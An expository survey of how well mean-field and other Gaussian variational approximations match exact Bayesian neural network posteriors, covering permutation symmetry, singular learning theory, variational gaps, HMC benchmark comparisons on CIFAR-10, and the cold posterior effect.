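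Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) ran the most direct test in a larger network, in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*. They drew 1,000 HMC samples for a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units and summarized them with an independent Gaussian for each weight, using that weight's mean and variance. They did this once with the raw samples and once after permuting the units of each sample to match a reference sample. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method chooses the same class as HMC. Total variation is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the method's predicted probabilities and HMC's.

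| Distribution over weights | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC samples | 98.43% | 1 | 0 |
| One Gaussian, raw samples | 11.11% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| One Gaussian, aligned samples | 82.34% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Mean-field variational fit | 98.11% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Gaussian fitted to the raw samples does little better than guessing because, as Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) explain in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, the exact posterior is an equal mixture over all permutations of the hidden units within each layer. Every hidden unit in a layer therefore has the same marginal distribution, and a Gaussian built from those marginals cannot give the units different roles.

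*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loss with a linear example. In the network $f(x) = \sum_m a_m b_m x$ with $M$ hidden units, suppose the data determine that the slope is $\beta$. Each weight then has posterior mean zero and nearly its prior variance, and the only trace of the data is a covariance of $\beta/M$ between $a_m$ and $b_m$. These covariances add up to the whole slope. A Gaussian with the same means and variances but independent weights has an average slope of zero.

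Alignment greatly improved Xiao and colleagues' Gaussian approximation, but it is still far from HMC. They suspect the matching algorithm, which may work poorly on samples with different losses. The independence assumption is another likely cause. Matching each weight's variance but dropping the correlations gives too much variance where the data lie, as it did in linear regression. Consistent with this, the mean weights of the aligned Gaussian reached 92.25%, ten points more than draws from it. The ordinary variational fit avoids the problem because it has narrower variances inside one copy, and its predictions were close to HMC's without correction for symmetry.

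*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a single sampling chain in a ReLU network with one hidden layer almost surely stays in one permutation copy. The argument treats the chain as a continuous evolution of the weights, but real HMC moves in jumps, and Xiao and colleagues' gain from alignment suggests that hidden units do change places.

Long sampling runs also show how misleading the marginals can be in large networks. Kobialka and colleagues took up to ten million samples. In their wider networks, the distributions of individual weights were smooth, centred on zero and close to the prior, and seemed easy for a mean-field Gaussian to match. But the same samples had strong, intricate correlations between weights, and showed no sign that the posterior ignored the data. Prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, so the number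 of functionally different regions that matter is probably small.

Variational fits look more alike once their units are aligned. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, trained pairs of mean-field posteriors from different random starts and permuted the units of one to bring its means and standard deviations as close as possible to the other's. Interpolating between the two Gaussians then caused almost no loss of predictive quality. They conjecture that this holds for variational solutions in general. If so, the fits would lie in one connected region, up to permutation, but the exact posterior in that region need not be Gaussian.

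Without alignment, the Gaussians between two fits predict badly even in very wide networks. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times its normal width. As the network widened, the mean weights at the midpoint between two fits came to predict well, but averaging predictions over weights drawn from the midpoint Gaussian still did not work well. Averaging two unrelated sets of means weakens the signal in each layer while the standard deviations hardly change, so the squared noise-to-signal ratio rose about fourfold. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint recovered most of the lost accuracy at the largest width.

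## A small network with unlimited data

The collapse in wide networks happens when the data stay fixed and the network grows. Here the network stays the same size and the number of observations $n$ grows without limit. People who say that a variational fit "converges" in this setting may mean any of three things:

- the fitted distribution concentrates on weights that give the true function;
- its variances approach the exact posterior variances, in proportion;
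- its KL divergence from the exact posterior, the variational gap, goes to zero.

A Gaussian variational posterior can recover the true function even though its variances stay wrong and its gap from the true posterior keeps growing as data are added. This can happen in models with only two weights.

### When the data determine every weight

Suppose that exactly one setting of the weights, $w^*$, describes the data best, and that the Fisher information matrix $V$ is invertible there. This matrix measures how well an average observation distinguishes nearby settings. In regression, it is the average of $\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top$ over the inputs, divided by the noise variance. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for large $n$ is then approximately Gaussian with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, under any prior with a smooth, positive density around $w^*$.

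A full-covariance Gaussian can match this limit, so its gap goes to zero if the posterior's tails are well behaved. A mean-field Gaussian can do so only if $V$ is diagonal. Using the linear regression formulas with $nV$ as the precision matrix, each fitted variance is $1/(nV_{pp})$. The fitted Gaussian and the limiting posterior therefore shrink at the same rate, so the mismatch in their shapes, and hence the gap, does not depend on the sample size.

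Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved the mean-field part of this result, including for models that do not contain the true distribution. The mean-field fit concentrates on the same $w^*$ as the exact posterior, and its mean has the same limiting distribution as the exact posterior mean. Its precision matrix keeps only the diagonal of the exact posterior's precision matrix. The theorem requires $w^*$ to be unique and the matrix that takes the place of $V$ to be invertible.

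For the two-weight regression with prior variance and noise variance 1, and inputs whose two components have mean square 1 and correlation 0.9, the limiting gap is $-\tfrac12\log(1 - 0.9^2)$, or 0.83 nats. Each fitted weight variance is 19% of the exact one. A 95% interval from the fitted posterior therefore contains the true weight about 61% of the time, whether there are a thousand observations or a billion.

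The predictions are much less affected. At the input $(1,-1)$, the exact predictive variance is ten times the mean-field one, but with 999 observations these variances are only 0.020 and 0.002. A new measurement also has noise of variance 1, so its total variance is 1.020 under the exact posterior and 1.002 under the mean-field one. Wang and Blei make the general point that if the model is wrong, the resulting error remains as data accumulate, while the difference between the variational and exact predictive distributions vanishes. They conclude that people who care about prediction should improve the model before the approximation.

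They also warn against judging error bars by the exact posterior when the model is wrong. In the example, if the real noise variance were 0.19 instead of the assumed 1, the mean-field intervals for the weights would have the correct width and the exact posterior's would be 2.3 times too wide.

### A direction that the data never test

Now put all the observations at the input $(1,1)$. No amount of data determines the difference between the two weights, so there is no unique $w^*$. The precision matrix has $1+n$ on its diagonal and $n$ elsewhere, which gives a gap of

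$$\tfrac12 \log \frac{(1+n)^2}{1+2n}$$

The table compares the two designs. The gap in the correlated design starts below 0.83 because the prior still matters a little at small $n$.

| Observations | Gap, inputs with correlation 0.9 | Gap, all inputs at (1,1) | Exact variance at (1,−1), all inputs at (1,1) | Mean-field variance at (1,−1), all inputs at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.2 |
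| 99 | 0.79 | 1.96 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 999 | 0.83 | 3.11 | 2 | 0.002 |

The mean-field fit becomes certain about a direction that the data don't constrain, because it uses the variance of each weight given the other, which shrinks with more measurements of the sum. At $(1,1)$, where the data lie, the predictions are fine because the fitted variance goes to zero, although it tends to twice the exact variance.

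A full-covariance Gaussian would still be exact here, because the undetermined direction is a straight line. In a network it is usually a curve.

### A tanh network with two weights

Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plot the posterior of the network

$$f(x) = a \tanh(bx)$$

for several sample sizes and true settings. Even with 5,000 observations, and even when the true $a$ and $b$ are both nonzero, the posterior is far from Gaussian.

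When both weights are nonzero, the Fisher information is invertible, so each of the two mirror-image copies, at $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$, eventually becomes Gaussian, but this can take a very large sample. Suppose that $a = b = 0.5$, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise variance is 1. Over this range $\tanh(bx)$ is almost a straight line, so the data quickly determine the product $ab$ but separate $a$ from $b$ only through the slight bend in the curve. At $n = 5{,}000$ the posterior is still a curved ridge along which $ab$ is nearly constant, and the Gaussian from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem has a standard deviation of 1.3 for $b$, when $b$ itself is 0.5. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.05 takes about 3.5 million observations.

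If the true function is zero everywhere, the posterior never becomes Gaussian. Every setting with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is then exactly right, so the posterior has the shape of a cross.

### The learning coefficient

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is always invertible. Other models, including neural networks, are singular. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the posteriors of singular models for large $n$.

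Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence from the true distribution of one observation to the distribution under weights $w$. In regression with noise variance 1, it is half the mean squared difference between the true function and the network's function. After $n$ observations, the likelihood of $w$ relative to the truth is roughly $e^{-nK(w)}$. The evidence, also relative to the truth, is the average of this ratio over the prior, which is about the prior probability that $K(w)$ is below $1/n$. It remains to find how fast this probability shrinks as $n$ grows.

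In a regular model with $d$ weights, $K$ is a quadratic bowl around $w^*$, so the region where $K < 1/n$ is an ellipsoid with width proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ in every direction and volume proportional to $n^{-d/2}$. In a singular model the region is larger, and its probability shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is its multiplicity. The coefficient is at most $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of weights.

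The zero function in the tanh network is an example of how a logarithm arises. Near the cross, $K$ is proportional to $a^2b^2$. If $K = a^2b^2$ and the prior is uniform on the unit square, the probability that $ab$ is below $\delta$ is $\delta(1 + \log(1/\delta))$. Setting $\delta = n^{-1/2}$ gives $n^{-1/2}(1 + \tfrac12\log n)$. So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, whereas a regular model with two weights has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$.

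The free energy is the negative logarithm of the evidence. Measured relative to the true distribution, it is

$$F(n) = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a term that stays bounded}$$

The second term has a minus sign because extra volume raises the evidence. Wei and Lau print a plus sign in their expansion, but their formula for the evidence implies a minus. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) gives the correct sign.

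The coefficient can be far below half the number of weights. For a tanh network with 280 hidden units and 560 weights, one input and a true function of zero, Wei and Lau list $\lambda = 8.36$, where a regular model of that size would have 280. Exact values are rare, except mainly for linear networks with one hidden layer, where *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with finding the coefficient for every combination of layer sizes and rank. ReLU networks need separate treatment because the theory assumes smooth functions and ReLU has a kink. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) bounds the exact free energy of deep ReLU networks, and the bound does not rise when the network has more layers than the true function needs.

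### The best Gaussian on the cross

The variational free energy is the negative ELBO. Its smallest value for a family of distributions exceeds $F(n)$ by exactly the variational gap. If that smallest value grows like $\lambda_{\text{vfe}} \log n$, the gap is about

$$(\lambda_{\text{vfe}} - \lambda)\log n$$

For $K = a^2b^2$ and standard Gaussian priors, the best mean-field Gaussian can be found by hand. The algebra becomes simple after replacing the log-likelihood with its expected value $-nK$, as Bhattacharya and colleagues do. Let $a$ and $b$ have fitted variances $s^2$ and $t^2$. Nonzero means would only raise the cost, so the quantity to minimize is

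$$n s^2 t^2 + \tfrac12(s^2 - 1 - \log s^2) + \tfrac12(t^2 - 1 - \log t^2)$$

For a given product $s^2t^2$, the sum $s^2 + t^2$ is smallest when the two are equal. Their common value $v$ then satisfies $2nv^2 + v = 1$, which gives $v \approx 1/\sqrt{2n}$ and a variational free energy of about $\tfrac12\log(2n) - \tfrac12$. Its leading term, $\tfrac12 \log n$, is the same as that of the exact free energy, so $\lambda_{\text{vfe}} = \lambda$. The fit misses only the $\log\log n$ term.

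| Observations | Exact free energy | Best mean-field Gaussian | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.22 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 4.46 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.40 | 6.76 | 1.36 |

The gap grows without limit as the number of observations increases, but it is still only about 2 nats at a trillion observations. The best full-covariance Gaussian is the mean-field one, because a correlation of $\rho$ between $a$ and $b$ multiplies the average of $a^2b^2$ by $1 + 2\rho^2$ and also increases the KL term.

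Despite that small gap, the fit has a large error in the weights. With a million observations, the posterior standard deviation of $a$ is about 0.35 under the exact posterior, because $a$ can be large wherever $b$ is close to zero, but 0.027 under the fit. The Gaussian covers the centre of the cross and leaves out the arms. But the network is almost the line $abx$ near the cross, and the variance of the slope $ab$ is $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ under the fit and $4.4 \times 10^{-7}$ under the exact posterior. *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2011) describes how, in models like this, a simple distribution over functions corresponds to a very complicated one over weights.

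Bhattacharya and colleagues prove a broader result for every singular model in "normal form", where $K$ is a product of powers of the coordinates. They approximate the posterior by a product of arbitrary one-dimensional distributions, and the best such product always matches $\lambda \log n$. For two weights, they show that it never does better, so it misses the $\log\log n$ term whenever $m = 2$. Their optimal factors have densities proportional to $u^{h}e^{-\beta u^{2k}}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, where $h$ and $k$ depend on the model. For $K = a^2b^2$ these are Gaussians cut off at 0 and 1, which is why an ordinary Gaussian does so well here, but for other powers they are not Gaussian.

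Any singular model, including a neural network, can be brought into the theorem's normal form piece by piece, but only by a change of coordinates that nobody can compute in general. Independence in the new coordinates is also not independence between the original weights. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that their algorithm got the wrong rate of growth for the tanh network in its original weights. Since $|\tanh(bx)|$ is never larger than $|bx|$, the network's $K$ is at most a constant times $a^2b^2$, so the independent Gaussian above gets $\tfrac12\log n$ in the original weights too. The family therefore contains a Gaussian with the right rate, which the algorithm evidently failed to find.

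### Gaps that grow with log n

The cross is an unusually favorable case for a Gaussian approximation. When the linear network $f(x) = abx$ has a nonzero true slope $c$, the correct settings form the curve $ab = c$ instead. The data determine one number, the slope, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

An independent Gaussian must have nonzero means for both weights, or its average slope would be zero. Changing either weight then changes the slope, so both standard deviations have to shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The two weights each add $\tfrac12\log n$ to the KL term, so $\lambda_{\text{vfe}} = 1$. The gap grows like $\tfrac12\log n$.

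A full-covariance Gaussian can stretch along a tangent to the curve, but the curve bends away from the tangent. Moving a distance $\delta$ along the tangent changes the slope by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$, and the network still fits the data only while $\delta$ is below about $n^{-1/4}$. This direction therefore adds $\tfrac14\log n$ to the gap between the Gaussian and the true posterior.

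| Model | Exact $\lambda$ | Gap, mean-field | Gap, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, inputs with correlation 0.9 | 1 | tends to 0.83 | none |
| Linear regression, all inputs at (1,1) | 1/2 | grows like $\tfrac12\log n$ | none |
| $f = abx$, true slope not zero | 1/2 | grows like $\tfrac12\log n$ | grows like $\tfrac14\log n$ |
| $f = abx$, true slope zero | 1/2 | grows like $\log\log n$ | grows like $\log\log n$ |

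The same counting works for larger linear networks. One of Wei and Lau's test models has five inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, for 14 weights in total. The true matrix has full rank, and $\lambda$ is 5, half the number of entries in the $2 \times 5$ product matrix. An independent Gaussian has to be narrow in all 14 weights, which gives $\lambda_{\text{vfe}} = 7$ and a gap of about $2\log n$.

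In the network that Zhang and Randrianarisoa solved, with $d$ inputs, one output and $M$ hidden units, the exact coefficient is $d/2$ when the true function is not zero. The best mean-field fit uses one unit and narrows its $d + 1$ weights. Each of the other $M - 1$ units must narrow its output weight to stay switched off, so $\lambda_{\text{vfe}} = (d + M)/2$ and the gap grows like $\tfrac{M}{2}\log n$. With 16 units, every tenfold increase in the data adds about 18 nats. The switched-off units therefore add to the gap even though they contribute nothing to the output. At any fixed width, enough data will still turn the useful unit on, because the threshold width in their theorem grows with the square of $n$.

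For the tanh network with 280 units and a true function of zero, each unit's contribution to the output must shrink separately under the variational posterior, because independent contributions cannot cancel. Each unit adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the variational free energy, so $\lambda_{\text{vfe}}$ is 140, while the exact value is 8.36. The exact posterior covers a much larger region of weights because units with correlated weights can cancel one another in many ways.

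*Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance* (Nakajima and Watanabe, 2007) derives these coefficients for linear networks with one hidden layer and finds that the variational free energy is typically close to the exact one. The examples above suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the layer sizes and on how many hidden units the true function needs.

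### Why a smaller gap need not predict better

For the exact posterior, the free energy determines the expected prediction error. The ratio $p(D_{n+1})/p(D_n)$ is the model's probability for observation $n+1$ given the first $n$. The expected prediction error, which is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predictive one, is therefore the expected increase $F(n+1) - F(n)$. Since $F$ grows like $\lambda\log n$, the error is about $\lambda/n$.

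The ELBO has no such identity, because each new observation changes both the variational fit and the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence. The error of the variational predictions is about $\lambda_{\text{vge}}/n$, where $\lambda_{\text{vge}}$ is a separate coefficient ("vge" stands for variational generalization error).

The network $f(x) = abx$ shows how far apart the coefficients can be. Let $\gamma$ be the least-squares slope, with noise variance 1 and inputs whose average square is 1, so that the standard error of $\gamma$ is $1/\sqrt n$. For large $n$, minimizing the variational free energy gives a mean slope of

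$$\gamma - \frac{1}{n\gamma} \;\text{ if } |\gamma| > \frac{1}{\sqrt n}, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

With 100 observations, the variational fit shrinks an estimated slope of 0.3 to 0.267 and one of 0.08 to exactly zero. Nakajima and Watanabe proved the general version for linear networks, where the fit behaves like a positive-part James–Stein estimator, which shrinks noisy estimates and sets the weakest to zero. When data are plentiful, the only overpruning left is that the fit switches off units whose signal is within the noise.

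| True slope | Variational error × $n$ | Least-squares error × $n$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.17 | 0.5 | grows like $\log\log n$ |
| Two standard errors | 0.73 | 0.5 | – |
| Fixed, not zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | grows like $\tfrac12\log n$ |

The exact posterior predicts about as well as least squares in the first and last rows, since $\lambda = 1/2$ in both. When the true slope is zero, the approximation beats the exact posterior by a factor of three, because it sets weak slopes to zero, which is correct here. When the slope is fixed and nonzero, the gap is much larger, but the approximation predicts as well as the exact posterior. A full-covariance Gaussian would halve that gap and leave the leading error unchanged. The fit does worst when the true slope is about as large as the noise in its estimate.

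Wei and Lau call a problem favourable if $\lambda_{\text{vge}}$ is below $\lambda_{\text{vfe}}$, because lowering the variational free energy then gives some control over the prediction error. In an unfavourable problem, a fit can have a tiny gap and still predict badly. Wei and Lau cite Nakajima and Watanabe's results as showing that linear networks can give either type of problem, depending on the layer sizes and the rank of the true function. Nobody knows which type is more common among the networks people use. Hayashi (2018) notes in *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that theory rarely gives the variational prediction error.

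Even in favourable problems, the family with the smaller gap can have the larger prediction error. Wei and Lau saw this in experiments with normalizing flows, which use an invertible network to turn a simple base distribution into a complicated one. They compared a Gaussian base with a generalized gamma base, which suits the normal form, on models with up to 560 weights.

With small flows, the gamma base reached a clearly lower variational free energy in the linear and ReLU networks. Its predictions were consistently better for the linear networks but not for the ReLU networks. In one tanh network with 115 hidden units, the gamma base had worse free energy but better predictions. The usual ranking of approximations by test log-likelihood can therefore differ from their ranking by closeness to the posterior.

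### Consistency, and what it leaves out

None of these growing gaps stops the fit from finding the true function. For any function $g$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[g(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) + \log \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[e^{g(w)}\big]$$

Let $g$ be a small constant times $n$ times the squared distance between the network's function and the true one. If the exact posterior concentrates on the true function, the last term grows more slowly than $n$. Dividing by $n$ then bounds the average error under $q$ by a constant times the sum of the exact posterior's error and the gap divided by $n$. If the gap grows like $\log n$, its contribution to this bound goes to zero as $n$ increases.

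Zhang and Gao turned this argument into a general theorem in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions* (2020). The variational posterior approaches the truth at least as fast as the exact posterior does, up to an extra term equal to the smallest expected KL divergence divided by $n$.

How much data this takes depends on the coefficients. For the 280-unit tanh network, the gap per observation is about 0.12 nats at $n = 10{,}000$ and 0.002 nats at a million. The exact posterior's expected error is below 0.001 at $n = 10{,}000$. The bound may be pessimistic, but at $n = 10{,}000$ it gives little assurance that the approximation is accurate.

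Two papers apply this kind of argument to networks that grow with the data. *Statistical Foundation of Variational Bayes Neural Networks* (Bhattacharya and Maiti, 2021) proves that mean-field Gaussian posteriors concentrate around the true distribution of the data, under conditions on the prior and on how fast the network grows. *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2020) uses a prior and a variational family in which many weights are exactly zero. With these, the variational posterior converges at nearly the best possible rate for smooth functions, and choosing the architecture by its ELBO does not cause overfitting.

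Such results require limits on network size. In the odd-activation networks that Coker and colleagues studied, the fit returns to the prior if width grows faster than $n^2$, however much data there is. Chérief-Abdellatif avoids the problem differently, by allowing weights to be exactly zero, because a weight that is zero under both the prior and the fit adds very little to the KL term.

All of these theorems measure error on inputs distributed like the training data, so they don't cover the variance elsewhere. Foong and colleagues' bound for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks shows how that variance can be too small. Suppose the data always come from two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. As $n$ grows, the variance of a consistent mean-field fit goes to zero at both clusters, and by the bound it must also go to zero at the origin. The exact posterior stays uncertain there because no observation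 ever falls between the clusters.

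## Image classifiers compared with long sampling runs

Image classifiers have too many weights for the exact calculations used in the small cases, and the limit theorems do not give the size of a Gaussian approximation's error. The most direct way to measure that error is to sample from the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for networks of a kind used in practice. Other researchers have since judged approximations against these samples.

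### Sixty million passes over the training set

The main network was a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, and the data were 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues changed the usual setup so that the posterior would be well defined and easier to sample. Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a normalization that handles each image separately. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate. They also left out data augmentation (training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images) because augmentation doesn't correspond to any ordinary likelihood.

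Longer HMC paths make successive samples less alike. They set the path length to $\pi/2$ times the prior standard deviation. If the posterior were a spherical Gaussian with that standard deviation, such a path would cover a quarter of an oscillation, and its end point would not depend on where it started. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps small enough for most proposals to be accepted, each path took 70,248 steps. Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set, so one sample takes as much computation as 70,248 epochs of ordinary training.

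The sampling run used three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 of each. The three chains together took about 61 million epochs, compared with 500 for an ordinary network and 800 for the mean-field fit used as a comparison. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, each sample took about an hour, so each chain took 12 days.

No test can prove that a chain has converged. The main check was $\hat R$, which compares the variance of a quantity pooled over all the chains with its average variance within one chain. It is close to 1 if the quantity varies as much within each chain as it does across all of them together. About 91% of the predicted class probabilities on the test images had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most individual weights also met this threshold, but some had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. That alone does not indicate a problem,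 since swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The chains also began from different random weights, whereas Farquhar started his small-network chains at the optimum of a mean-field fit.

The samples do not seem to come from a single Gaussian. On a plane through three samples from the same chain, the posterior density appeared to have three separate peaks.

### How far the mean-field fit is from the samples

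Izmailov and colleagues compared the samples with a mean-field Gaussian, whose means they initialized at a trained network's weights, and with two kinds of averaging that take less computation than the long sampling runs. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here 50, trained from different random starts. Stochastic-gradient samplers add noise to ordinary training steps so that the path of the weights roughly follows the posterior. SGLD is the basic version, SGHMC adds momentum, and a cyclical version alternates large and small steps.

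For digits, Xiao and colleagues measured closeness to HMC by agreement on the chosen class and by total variation between the predicted probabilities. If HMC gives an image 70% cat and 30% dog and a method gives 90% and 10%, the two agree on the class but the total variation is 0.2. The top row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two, which shows how close a method could reasonably be expected to get.

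| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |

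The mean-field fit was clearly better than the single network, on accuracy as well as on closeness to HMC. But it was the worst of the methods that average over weights, and it chose a different class from HMC on 11% of the images, against 6% between HMC chains. HMC also had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a film-review dataset. (The paper's text puts the ensemble ahead of SGLD and SGHMC in total variation on these images, but its own figures have it slightly behind.)

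The mean-field fit's predictions were more confident than HMC's, which is surprising because in linear regression it gave too much variance on familiar inputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a classifier's confidence depends on more than the variance of its outputs. HMC also averages over quite different functions. On some test images, some of its samples give nearly all the probability to the right class and others give it to a wrong one. A Gaussian around one trained network probably captures less of that disagreement. The extra confidence helped calibration, because HMC's confidence was below its accuracy. The mean-field fit and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated of all the methods.

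These results can't be attributed to the diagonal covariance alone, because the Gaussian also covers only one region of weight space and the ensemble used about 30 times as much computation.

### One Gaussian or several

A NeurIPS competition in 2021 scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of HMC samples, not by accuracy. The organizers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), lists a light track that used only CIFAR-10 and an extended track that added medical images and the UCI regression datasets with a gap in the training inputs. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that there were hundreds of submissions and that every winning entry approximated several modes of the posterior. According to *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Thomas Möllenhoff and four colleagues won both tracks with an ensemble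 of mean-field Gaussians, each fitted with an early version of the optimizer IVON.

So independent Gaussians came closest to HMC when several were combined. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested this more systematically against the 2021 samples. Ensembles of IVON fits had the lowest total variation from HMC on the original test images and at every level of image corruption. Ensembles of SWAG fits, whose low-rank covariance allows some correlations, came a close second. In this comparison, covering more regions helped, but allowing correlations within each Gaussian brought no visible benefit.

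They also found that a single IVON fit was closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was, the reverse of the order in the table above. Both studies fitted an independent Gaussian and compared it with samples from the 2021 project, so the choice of family can't explain the reversal. The optimizer or the size of the ensemble might. These rankings evidently depend on how well each method is trained, and a poor optimizer makes a family look worse than it is.

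Because closeness to HMC is not the usual goal, Seligmann and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers for animal photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells, and tested them on data from new places, years or laboratory batches. Ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than any single approximation. The mean-field fits were as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on the animal and satellite images but significantly less accurate than the non-variational methods on the cell images. Replacing each network in an ensemble with a Gaussian or a dropout model improved results only slightly.

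### Corrupted images, where the samples themselves do badly

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on test images altered by 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities, and HMC did worst.

| Method | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Total variation from HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.64% | 70.91% | 0.133 |
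| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.63% | 76.43% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.45% | 75.40% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 0.334 |

The mean-field fit is 4.5 points more accurate than the distribution it is supposed to approximate. A better approximation would have lost that advantage. Among the three samplers and ensembles above it in the table, those closer to HMC do not tend to be more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results on corrupted data may even be a sign of a poor approximation.

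Their explanation is that each HMC sample fits the training data less well than a trained network does. Averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. They reproduced the effect on handwritten digits using a network with two hidden layers. With strong noise added to the images, the trained network classified about 60% correctly and a single HMC sample about 20%. Changing the prior's scale did not close the gap, but lowering the temperature to 0.001 did.

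The linear model suggests why individual samples are so fragile. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal, so the data determine the sum of their weights much better than the difference, which keeps nearly its full prior variance in the exact posterior. When noise makes neighbouring pixels unequal, each network sampled from the exact posterior multiplies the gap between them by an almost random number. A mean-field fit is far too certain about the difference between the weights (ten times too certain in the example with nine observations). This is an inference error, but it makes the predictions steadier. It would not help with a pixel that is zero in every training image, because both the exact posterior and the best mean-field Gaussian leave that pixel's weights at the prior.

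Although HMC did poorly on some unfamiliar data, it was slightly better than the ensemble at using the network's confidence to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. HMC scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method designed for this task scored 0.99.

The reference is also least reliable on shifted data. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the released chains and found that they agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% in some shifted datasets. Their accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, and one chain was less robust than the other two on all of them. So the chains had not fully mixed even in their predictions, which makes the distances in the last column less reliable. This matters less for the finding that HMC is fragile, because average accuracy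 on corrupted images varied by only about one point between chains.

### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had raised a more basic doubt about whether the true posterior itself predicts well. They used a stochastic-gradient method to sample the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a range of temperatures. At $T = 1$, the Bayesian posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single trained network. Accuracy and likelihood both improved greatly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and were still better at $T = 0.0001$ than at $T = 1$. A film-review classifier did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

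This is the cold posterior effect. Setting $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to counting every image ten times and making the prior variance ten times smaller, which Bayes' rule does not justify if the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues asked, if the true posterior is poor, "what is the use of more accurate approximations?" They also listed published variational methods that had quietly multiplied the KL term by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001.

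The effect must come from the inference, the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues argued that it did not come from the inference. They generated data from networks of up to three layers of ten units, drawn from the prior, so that $T = 1$ had to be best on average. It was best with their sampler, whose results also agreed with HMC. On the real classifiers, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause. A network drawn from it typically assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes, and the effect grew with the network's depth and width. But changing the prior variance did not remove the effect.

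Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with HMC. Their samples at $T = 1$ outperformed single networks and deep ensembles on the same two architectures. They tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. They then ran Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10 and disabled its components one at a time.

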